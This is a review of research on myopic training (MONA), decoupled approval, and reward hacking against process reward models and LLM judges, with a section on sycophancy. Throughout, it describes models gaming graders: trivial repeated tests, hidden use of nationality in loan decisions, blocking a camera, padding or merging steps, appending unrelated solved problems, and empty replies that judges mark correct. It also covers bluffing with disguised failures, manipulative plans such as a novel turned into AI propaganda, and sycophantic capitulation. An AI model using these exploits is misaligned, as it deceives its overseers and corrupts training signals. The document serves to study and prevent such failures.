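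The theorem also describes what training rewards, not what a trained model will do. A model could carry out a multi-step hack because of habits or goals that training did not create. It could also find one by accident, if the setup for a long hack happens to score well within the agent's short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues say this possibility prevents a straightforward proof that myopic training rules out a given class of hacks, though they consider a hack found by accident much less dangerous than one that training has searched for. Looking further ahead also does not always bring more reward. In a small decision problem they construct, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

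Two other works raise doubts about what a myopically trained model might learn. Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that short training episodes can still make scheming more likely if they are meant to produce long-term optimisation. MONA's approval rewards steps for their long-term promise, so the argument plausibly applies to it. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes two players in a prisoner's dilemma who care only about their own payoff. If a random process is likely enough to swap their actions, neither has a reason to defect, since a player who defects may be defecting against themselves. Similarly, an agent with short-sighted motives might still deceive people if it can't tell whether it is in training or in use.

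### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which they knew what the hack would be, and compared ordinary training with MONA in each. In the two language-model tasks, they used Gemini 1.5 Flash and gave both methods the same step rewards.

In the coding task, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate, fixed copy of Gemini graded the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the code depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted the agent to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

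After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. On a list-sorting problem, every test used the same already sorted list, and the agent's code returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the reward measured during training but did better on high-quality tests that the agent never saw.

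Filan asked why MONA should avoid trivial tests, since they are correct and ought to score as well as any others. Lindner replied that if the grader had rewarded only correctness, training would not have pushed the model towards or away from trivial tests. He thought the good result probably came mainly from the grader also favouring thorough tests, although nobody had told it to. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. It therefore seems likely that myopic training only removed the incentive to write easy tests, and that the model wrote better ones because of a helpful bias in the grader. If the charity's grader had given the easy plan 0.7, the same as the honest plan, myopic training would not have favoured either.

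The coding task also allowed a single-step hack, in which the model wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. Lindner said this sometimes happened, more often under ordinary training than under MONA. The researchers discouraged it with the length penalty.

The loan task required the agent to summarise an application without referring to the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only that summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$. The ordinary agent exceeded this limit, although the monitor hardly ever penalised it. Its performance fell sharply when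 the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, so its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The monitor had little effect on the results. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the results were qualitatively the same. They suspect that Gemini tended not to mention nationality even before training, and that this shaped what it explored. The loan task is therefore good evidence about myopic training but weak evidence about the effect of approval.

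In the last task, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice. The researchers computed approval from a policy that always pushed in a single box, sometimes adding random noise, and varied how far ahead the agent optimised. A fully myopic agent with accurate approval did the task properly. Agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. When approval was noisier, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large noise, some horizon let them do it well without hacking.

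In another version, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed the habit. So MONA did not work only by steering the agent away from the hack before the agent tried it.

These experiments show that step rewards can produce multi-step hacking when an algorithm adds them up. They provide much less evidence about persuasion. The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy already known to behave well, so it had no systematic blind spot to exploit. The coding task's grader happened to err in a useful direction. The experiments also did not test whether the models represented their graders, and most of the direct evidence that models do this comes from models not known to have been trained on step rewards.

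### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they computed approval in the loan task. They had a frozen model (one no longer being trained) decide on the loan from the agent's summary, and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. Training was still myopic, but hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality.

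The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that nothing later in the task affects the approval. If the grader finishes the task and scores the result, the agent's action can affect its current reward through later events. The agent can learn what influences the frozen model, even though that model can't adapt to the agent. The agent is then rewarded at the first step for both halves of the hack.

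For this reason, MONA's approval must not depend on observed consequences, which rules out several popular methods of labelling steps automatically. Labels from sampled continuations are, in effect, outcome rewards moved to an earlier step. A process reward model trained on such labels would not provide MONA's protection, even if the training algorithm were myopic.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

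| How the grader arrives at approval | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help if the grader finished the task | Among the safest, but limits the agent to plans the grader could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does | Still quite safe, because the grader has to see why the step helps |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that a hack produces it |
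| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the grader into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator, and uses the result | Excludes only hacks that rely on something the simulator leaves out |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality, and uses the result | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers expect the second method to be right in many cases and used it for the main language-model experiments. The frozen model in the loan task is an example of the fourth method.

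Filan and Lindner discussed a weakness of the third method at length. If a grader doesn't foresee that a plan will earn a high reward later, it has no reason to approve of the plan. If it foresees the reward and understands the illegitimate means, it will disapprove. The problem arises when a grader predicts the high reward but not how the agent will get it. Lindner thought this would be uncommon for a person thinking a plan through, though he agreed that a prediction market could fail in this way. Filan offered another case, in which an agent sets up a company or a computer program and gives it a target. A grader might correctly predict that the company will hit its target without knowing how it will do so. Lindner called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said that they had no general answer to it.

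*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) later replaced exact approval with a learned grader. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data the MONA researchers had released. Ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases and intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA with exact approval had 0% hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. Heath then trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action belonged to intended or hacked behaviour, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best run had no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour.

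This is a pilot on a four-by-four grid. The new runs lasted 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the 0% may reflect poor training more than good oversight. The classifiers were also trained on examples of the hack, so they didn't test MONA's main intended benefit, which is preventing hacks that the grader can't recognise. We still don't know whether an agent trained for longer would learn to do the task or to exploit the classifiers.

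### Tampering with the current score

Suppose an agent can press a button that adds 1 to whatever score the grader enters. The grader's true approval is 0.7 for working on the current task and 0.1 for pressing the button. The recorded scores are 0.7 for working and 1.1 for pressing the button, so even a fully myopic agent learns to press it. MONA's theorem does not rule this out, because the button affects the current reward.

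Decoupled approval, the 2020 method of Uesato and colleagues, addresses this kind of tampering. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out $a$ and asks the grader about $k$. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the true approval of the second action and $c_{s'}$ is the corruption caused by the state the agent has moved into, the recorded score is

$$\tilde d=\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$$

The algorithm then makes $k$ more or less likely according to this score. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent has just pressed the button. On average, a question about working scores $0.7+p$ and a question about pressing scores $0.1+p$. Working scores 0.6 higher whatever $p$ is, so training shifts the agent towards working.

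The general proof has the same structure. The expected update is the one the agent would get from true approval, plus an extra term caused by the corruption:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=0$$

The corruption depends on $a$ and not on $k$, so the two expectations separate, and the second is always zero. The grader doesn't need to know that tampering is possible. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with methods that require the grader to disapprove of tampering explicitly, which may fail when an agent finds a kind of tampering the grader doesn't recognise.

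The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to every answer. That reasonably describes a button, but not a person whose judgement has changed, such as Christiano's hacked Hugh, who rated the hack higher and doing nothing lower. In such a case the corruption depends on the question, so the guarantee no longer holds. The theory also assumes that the grader knows the environment well enough to give accurate approval, and the experiments used a synthetic approval signal that met this assumption. If a bad plan persuades the grader without any tampering, the grader's own approval, $\delta$, is wrong, and decoupling would reinforce the plan.

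### Does myopic training deserve the trouble?

Farquhar and colleagues cite *Arguments against myopic training*, a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo, who also co-wrote the decoupled approval paper. Ngo questions the whole approach. He objects that judging actions by their predicted consequences is much harder than observing the actual ones, and he doubts that it makes agents safer.

Part of his argument is mathematical. Let $M(s,a)$ be any approval function. Ngo shows that there is always an ordinary reward function with the same best policy:

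$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

The charity's plans illustrate the conversion if $\gamma=1$ and the second-step approvals are the best available after each plan. The converted first-step rewards are $0.7-0.6=0.1$ for the honest plan, $0.5-1.0=-0.5$ for the easy plan and $0.9-0.5=0.4$ for the persuasive one. Adding the second-step rewards gives totals of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, equal to the original first-step approvals. An agent trained over the whole task on $R$ should therefore choose the same plan as an agent trained myopically on $M$. If planning ahead helps one agent choose well, it should help the other too. Ngo concludes that myopic training does not inherently produce short-sighted thinking.

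Defenders of myopic training accepted this conclusion but did not think short-sightedness was the main benefit. They argued that small errors in an outcome reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval probably won't. Almost any simple outcome reward makes it useful to gain resources and power, whereas approval does so only if the grader approves of gaining them. They cited an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles instead of finishing the race, which a person judging each action would not have approved.

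Ngo replied that someone watching closely enough to withhold approval could also correct an ordinary reward. He also imagined a grader who approves of whatever will lead to more berries. Such a grader will approve of gaining power if that leads to more berries. The defenders expected a human to object to an attempted takeover however many berries it would produce. These claims can both be true because approval recreates the problem of outcome rewards when the grader looks only at predicted results, but not when the grader also objects to certain means.

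In Ngo's most important example, a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans a bestseller that gradually becomes propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the grader has to imagine the rest of the book. If the imagined propaganda influences the grader, the first paragraph gets a higher score, and training reinforces the plan to manipulate. A grader who can't imagine the book in that much detail is safe from the propaganda, but Ngo thinks such a grader also couldn't approve other plans that depend on details, such as making the particular nuts and bolts that a rocket will need months later.

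Filan put the novel example to Lindner, who agreed that a manipulative policy could be optimal even under myopic training but doubted that training would find it. He said the argument starts with a model that already plans against its overseers, whereas training improves a model gradually, and at each stage the setup for a hack tends to look odd to the grader. Filan then described a gradual route, which he admitted was unrealistic. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce a mild intoxicant. The grader foresees being pleasantly woozy and approving of it later, so he approves now, and training makes the next batch slightly stronger. Lindner didn't dispute the logic, but said the outcome reward had leaked into the approval, which MONA's design is supposed to avoid.

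Ngo and MONA both expect manipulation to return if the grader simply works out the consequences and scores them, but they disagree about whether a grader can give useful approval in any other way. Ngo thinks a grader who trains a highly capable agent will in effect have to evaluate outcomes, so it would be easier to look at the real ones. Defenders of step-level approval hope that graders with AI help will stay ahead of the agents they train, and that people can judge many actions without forecasting everything that follows. The experiments so far don't settle this, because the tasks had two steps or took place on a small grid.

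Some theory supports the claim that approval can train an agent to outperform its grader. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, perfect myopic training produces an agent at least as good as the expert. Lindner expects the improvement to be large, since he finds it much easier to recognise a good research proposal than to think of one. But a MONA agent, like Arthur, misses good strategies that its grader can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, because the harm these systems can do is still limited.

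Their example of a good strategy that MONA would probably miss is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts at first took for a mistake. Filan, who follows computer Go, replied that the professionals did not dismiss the move once they had seen it, so strong human graders might have given it a fair score. He suggested measuring how much performance MONA sacrifices by training a Go program on the approval of a model that plays like a good amateur, then seeing how far the program gets beyond amateur level.

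## How do models exploit automated step graders?

In MONA's experiments, the graders had few faults that training could exploit. Process reward models and language-model judges have more of these faults, and since 2025 several groups have trained models against them for long enough to find some. A model can gain reward when a grader scores a bad step too highly. It can also exploit the rule that combines the step scores, even if every score is right.

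### From step scores to a reward

A process reward model gives scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ to the $n$ steps of a solution. Ordinary training credits each step with its own score plus the discounted scores that follow, but developers can instead reward the average score or the lowest one. In the egg problem, the faulty solution correctly finds that there are 36 eggs and then makes two errors. Suppose the model splits the correct step into three: there are 3 boxes, each box holds 12 eggs, and 3 × 12 = 36. A grader that gives 1 to a correct step and 0 to an incorrect one should give each of these steps a 1.

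| Solution | Correct steps | Sum | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Faulty, with the first step split | 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |

Without doing any more mathematics, the model raises its total score to match the sound solution's and nearly doubles its average, but its lowest score stays at 0.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used an average of this kind as part of a reward. If the grader marks $k$ of $n$ steps correct, and $y$ is 1 when its final verdict on the answer is yes and 0 when it is no, the reward for a properly formatted solution is

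$$r=0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y$$

If the final verdict on both faulty solutions is no, the original earns 0.13 and the padded one 0.24. The algorithm can magnify this difference, which is small beside the 0.6 for a correct answer, because it compares each solution only with the model's other attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts fail and half of them are padded. The mean is then 0.187 and the standard deviation 0.053, so the padded attempts get +1 and the others get −1. A group in which half the attempts were completely right and half earned nothing would get the same values. Padding raises the reward only for solutions in which the grader finds errors.

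### Padding, merging and appending

Rahman and colleagues trained Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B after teaching it to mark off each step with tags. Their main grader was a 14-billion-parameter model that wrote a reason and a verdict for every step before giving its final verdict. Under the mixed reward above, solutions grew steadily longer. The model solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270, reaching the right answer both times. The longer solution used separate steps for remarks such as "a number written in base $b$ is a number in base $b$". It also briefly listed 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16. If the grader marked that step wrong, the reward would fall by 0.4/39, or about 0.01, while a single wrong step in the shorter solution would reduce it by about 0.02. The mixed reward gave the lowest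 test accuracy of the four ways in which the researchers used this grader's verdicts.

Another rule, taken from earlier work, had the opposite effect. It divided the reward for each correct step by the number of steps in the solution, so a correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a solution written as one correct step earned 1. The model learned to put everything inside a single pair of tags. The grader still tried to parse the contents as several steps, but it usually marked the first part correct, so the model kept getting credit.

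The most damaging exploit arose when the researchers rewarded only the grader's final verdict, not its step scores, and placed no limits on format. The model learned to attempt the set problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, asked how many minutes a walk would take, it answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received the full reward. With graders that checked each step, training rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. A comparison grader that gave only a verdict on the answer was not exploited until about training step 400, so checking each step gave no protection against this exploit.

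Rahman and colleagues fixed this by giving a reward only when a response contained exactly one marked answer with nothing after it. Training on the grader's final verdict then raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on the true answers. This is good evidence that a grader that examines steps can provide a useful reward, although the reward here was the grader's overall verdict rather than its step scores.

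The step labels also helped when the researchers used them more selectively, reinforcing only the correct steps in solutions that scored above the group's average and discouraging only the incorrect steps in those that scored below it. On three of the benchmarks, this method scored about three points higher than using the final verdict alone. Without a penalty on the number of steps, though, the model also padded its solutions. Longer solutions were harder for the grader to judge, and it marked few of their steps incorrect.

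### Rewarding the lowest score

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that adding up step scores is the main cause of reward hacking when developers train against process reward models. They trained a grader on PRM800K, the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, and used the grader to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 math problems. With summed scores, training collapsed by training step 25. The models learned to write preliminary thoughts about a problem without solving it.

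A model can exploit a step grader even when the grader scores the mathematics correctly. In one nine-step solution that Cheng and colleagues examined, the first three steps were preliminary thinking and the other six were an attempted solution. The grader correctly gave negative scores to the wrong steps. Summing the scores made the thinking steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely, so the model could raise its total score by writing thinking steps without attempting any calculations.

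Their alternative takes its idea from the way researchers use process reward models to select finished solutions, where the worst step often decides a solution's score. If $w$ is the lowest-scoring step, the credit for step $t$ becomes

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one share the blame because they led to it, and later steps get no credit. However many steps the model writes, its total credit cannot exceed the highest score that a single step can get. The researchers implement this approximately by reweighting the scores:

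$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

At the paper's setting of $T=0.1$, step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5 give the third step almost all the weight. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% |
| Summed step scores, at training step 80 | About 30% |
| Correct final answer | 48.3% |
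| Lowest step score | 49.3% |
| Lowest step score, with true answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Step rewards also made training faster. Runs that used the lowest score needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of final-answer training. But the figures for the trained models, except the collapsed run, come from the best version saved during training. Every run that relied on the process reward model alone eventually showed hacking. In the plotted run, hacking began at training step 270, when the rate of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward rose. A developer who wants the 49.3% model has to stop training before this happens, and needs some known correct answers to tell when to stop.

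In the late exploit, the model produced irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. The exploit suited the new rule because a reply with no mathematics has no bad step to lower the minimum. Cheng and colleagues consider this exploit inevitable with the current design of such graders, and suggest graders that write out their judgements as a possible remedy.

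Using true answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented the model from exploiting the grader in the researchers' main experiment, but this safeguard did not always work. When they doubled the weight of the process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B and kept the answer checks, training collapsed at step 365. The collapse took five updates. The model had begun to write long, highly repetitive responses that still contained the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and the process reward model's training data contained no such repetition. The researchers then gave zero reward to responses that a repetition detector flagged, but this did not help much because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

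They traced another exploit to the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from each reward. A baseline calculated per step penalised solutions with more steps even when their total process reward was the same, so the model moved towards writing one enormous step. Calculating the baseline per token (a word or part of a word) removed this bias.

### What step graders over-rate

A better rule for combining scores cannot help if the grader gives every step of a bad solution a high score. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two families of open process reward models. The Skywork graders estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the paper used the score after the last step. The Qwen grader looks for errors, so the paper used the lowest step score.

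Tiwari and colleagues first edited existing solutions. Rewording a solution or making it more verbose usually changed its score by less than 0.1, as it should. Changing the content had much less consistent effects. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question typically lowered the Skywork grader's score by about 0.8, but the Qwen grader mostly left the score high. When the researchers inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen grader heavily penalised some solutions and barely changed its scores for many others, while the Skywork grader generally applied weaker penalties. They also searched for strings of text that raise the scores of flawed solutions, which worked well against the smallest Skywork grader but failed against the Qwen grader.

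They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using only the graders' rewards. Scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. A model this small would solve few such problems under any reward, so the low accuracy does not show that training damaged it, but the high scores show that the graders rewarded wrong solutions. The Skywork grader encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, while the Qwen grader encouraged text so short that it had almost no content to get wrong. These short outputs closely resemble the empty replies that Cheng and colleagues saw under the same minimum rule.

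Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to stylistic shortcuts. This is compatible with the finding that rewording hardly matters, because the editing test tried a few ordinary changes of style, whereas training could search for whichever style the grader rated highest.

Flawed steps can also score highly when the model that writes them is not being trained. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) used process reward models to guide a search, in which a fixed language model proposed several next steps and the system kept the highest-scoring partial solutions. One step required $x$ to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, yet the grader scored it 0.973 and the system went on to a wrong answer. The researchers suspect that people who label training data favour certain stylistic features, such as familiar phrases or steps of a certain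 length, and that the grader learns to reward these as well as correctness.

Their fix changes the grader's score without retraining it. They first break the grader's internal activity into separate features and find those that differ most between high-scoring incorrect steps and all other steps. If $X$ is a step, $Y$ its score and $Z$ the strength of such a feature, the corrected score is

$$\hat R(X)=\sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,Z=z]\;P(Z=z)$$

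The correction recalculates the score with the feature set to each possible strength, then averages the results according to how common each strength is in the data. Across six combinations of three language models and two graders, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH dataset and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. The correction lowered the scores of over-rated steps by only about 0.04 on average, which can change a close decision but would usually leave a score of 0.973 high.

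Language-model judges can make even cruder mistakes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes training a model with a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, that graded outcomes rather than steps by comparing each response with a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge consistently marked correct.

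Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses of this kind, some just a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, the most effective response passed as correct 79.7% of the time with Llama 3 70B, 70.5% with Qwen2.5-72B, 28.9% with GPT-4o and 4.1% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Asking judges to reason first, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

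Retraining worked well against this weakness. The researchers kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The two judges trained on the combined set almost never accepted the ten empty responses, none of which appeared among the fragments. The larger judge still accepted a lone comma or full stop about 5% of the time on another set of questions. The smaller one agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, so it had not simply learned to reject more.

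### Does an exploit require a model of the grader?

Selection alone could have produced all of these exploits, including those that look calculated. Language models learn from text in which one exercise often follows another, so a model will occasionally finish a problem and start a second by chance. If the grader gives that response full marks, training makes the behavior more common, and the next round contains more examples to reinforce. The same process can explain how Cheng and colleagues' model got past the repetition detector. The detector misses some repetitive responses, and only those earn a reward.

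The experiments show that training selects for features the grader overrates and for whichever ways of dividing a solution into steps the reward rule favours. They do not show reward-seeking, because a model could write the same solutions with or without an internal representation of its grader. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to examine the model's reasoning or change its beliefs about how it is graded, which these experiments were not designed to do. Most of the direct evidence that models reason about their graders comes from models not known to have been trained on step rewards.

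Selection also helps explain why a single repair may not last. If developers fix one fault and continue training, the model can still find another by chance.

### Repairing the grader during training

One response is to look for the grader's mistakes before the model finds them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) pits two models against each other. One changes correct steps into incorrect ones that should still look right, and the other, the process reward model, learns to catch them. Another response is to keep updating the grader while the model trains.

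Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tried the second approach in an unusual setting, training a model that was itself a judge. The model read two responses, wrote critiques of them and picked one as better. With only two options, a judge can often choose correctly for bad reasons, and they found flawed critiques behind 20–30% of the correct choices made by several leading models. They therefore added a process reward for critiques that resembled those written by people, and used another language model to measure the resemblance.

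Their first measure was recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made. The judge learned to produce an excessive number of critiques, which raised its reward and lowered its performance on benchmarks. Suppose a person makes two criticisms and the judge makes twenty, including both of those. Its recall is perfect, although only a tenth of its criticisms match. Wang and colleagues switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's own points that match:

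$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times0.1\times1}{0.1+1}\approx0.18$$

The process reward requires a score above 0.5, so the list of twenty earns nothing. After longer training, the judge exploited the reward in another way, by repeating identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and its process reward rose while its choices got worse. The researchers then instructed the language model that measured resemblance to check for repeated arguments first. They do not report the size of either effect, or whether it occurred in their 7-billion-parameter judge, their 32-billion-parameter judge or both.

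With these repairs, the process reward helped. The judge received this reward only when it chose the right response, so it couldn't earn credit for a plausible critique attached to a wrong choice. On the validation set of HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, the smaller judge chose correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 71.3% when trained the same way without the process reward.

Human critiques were available for only part of the training data, so Wang and colleagues trained another grader to predict the process reward for the rest. When they left this grader fixed, it gradually became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed. It stayed accurate and produced better judges when they updated it at every training step, using fresh critiques that they could compare with human ones. This fix depends on a continuing supply of human critiques, much as Cheng and colleagues' best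 result depended on true answers.

Wang and colleagues also used their smaller judge to train another model. This model's responses won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4% against responses from a model trained by an outcome-only judge. They were also shorter, so length does not explain the result. However, four language models picked the winners, and language models also have weaknesses as judges.

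## Does training for approval produce persuasive but wrong reasoning?

Training against automated graders typically produced empty replies or solutions padded with trivial steps, which few people would accept. But a false step that looks sound can win approval from a person as well as from a machine. There is good evidence that training for approval can make such reasoning more convincing. In a 2024 experiment, training made models little or no better at their tasks but led people to accept many more of their wrong answers. However, the main experiments rewarded whole responses, not individual steps.

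### Why difficult problems encourage bluffing

Suppose a grader passes 95% of valid steps, 30% of invalid steps that look plausible, and 5% of visible failures, such as a calculation that breaks off halfway. The figures are invented. A model that makes an honest attempt finds a valid step with probability $p$ and otherwise fails visibly, so its expected score is

$$H(p)=0.95p+0.05(1-p)$$

A model that bluffs writes a plausible but invalid step every time and scores 0.30. An honest attempt scores 0.14 if the model can find a valid step 10% of the time, and 0.77 if it can find one 80% of the time. Bluffing scores higher when this probability, $p$, is below about 28%.

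A model can beat both strategies by making an honest attempt and disguising it if it fails.

| Chance of finding a valid step | Honest attempt | Bluff every time | Honest attempt, failures disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 28% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

Disguising failures adds $0.25(1-p)$ to the honest score, where $p$ is the chance that the model finds a valid step. The model gains from this whenever it sometimes fails, but the gain is more than four times as large on the hard problems ($p$ = 10%) as on the easy ones ($p$ = 80%). When the model disguises its failures, about 74% of the steps the grader approves on the hard problems are invalid, compared with 7% on the easy ones. A developer would see the score on the hard problems rise from 0.14 to 0.37, although the model finds valid steps no more often than before.

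Selection alone can make disguised failures more common, as it can with exploits of automated graders, so the model doesn't have to calculate any of this.

The answer depends most on the grader's 30% pass rate for plausible invalid steps. Supporters of step rewards expect this rate to be low when steps are small. If it were 10%, bluffing would raise the model's expected reward only on problems where the model finds a valid step less than about 6% of the time. But the rate may be higher on those problems, because they may be hard for the grader too, and it may rise during training if the model learns to write more convincing bluffs.

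### Sycophancy and the people who rate it

Much of the early evidence concerned sycophancy, which means telling a rater or user what they want to hear rather than what is true. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on arguments that users said they liked. They also often abandoned correct answers when users questioned them, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

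To find out whether human raters encourage this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a collection in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or agreed more with the user's beliefs. The researchers then modelled the raters' choices as

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

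Here $\phi_i$ is 1, 0 or −1, depending on how the two responses compare on feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that raters seem to give that feature. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

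Sharma and colleagues also tested whether difficulty matters. They collected 266 common misconceptions and ranked their difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to each being true. For each one, they wrote or generated a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive response that agreed with the mistake. They scored the responses with the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This model predicts which response a rater will prefer and was trained on both human and AI judgements. The persuasive falsehood scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood scored higher 45% of the time.

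Human raters also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and they couldn't look anything up, so they were probably misled by persuasive writing rather than by a wish to hear their own views confirmed. The result is therefore more relevant to step grading, where the rater is usually not the user either.

The effects of optimising for approval were mixed. Two forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When the researchers instead used the preference model to choose the best of up to 32 responses from another model, two of the three forms they measured became less common. The rewards all scored whole responses, and the study measured the models' behaviour but did not investigate whether the models internally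 represented their raters.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that human preferences explain less of the problem than researchers once thought. The study used a language-model judge on HH-RLHF and two other preference datasets to rate how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

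| Collection | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Raters often favoured agreement when the user was right, as they should. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own prompts, shows a stronger preference for agreeing with some bad claims. Community Alignment, whose organisers recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, shows a slight preference against agreeing with them. The incentive to agree therefore seems to depend on who rates the responses and what the organisers ask them to judge.

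A weak preference can still matter if training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which preference data tilt the reward and the tilted reward changes a model's behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of a tilted reward by training a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from a language-model judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because these were likely to make the judge favour agreement. After 1,000 training steps, models whose judges emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges played them down. Emphasising randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

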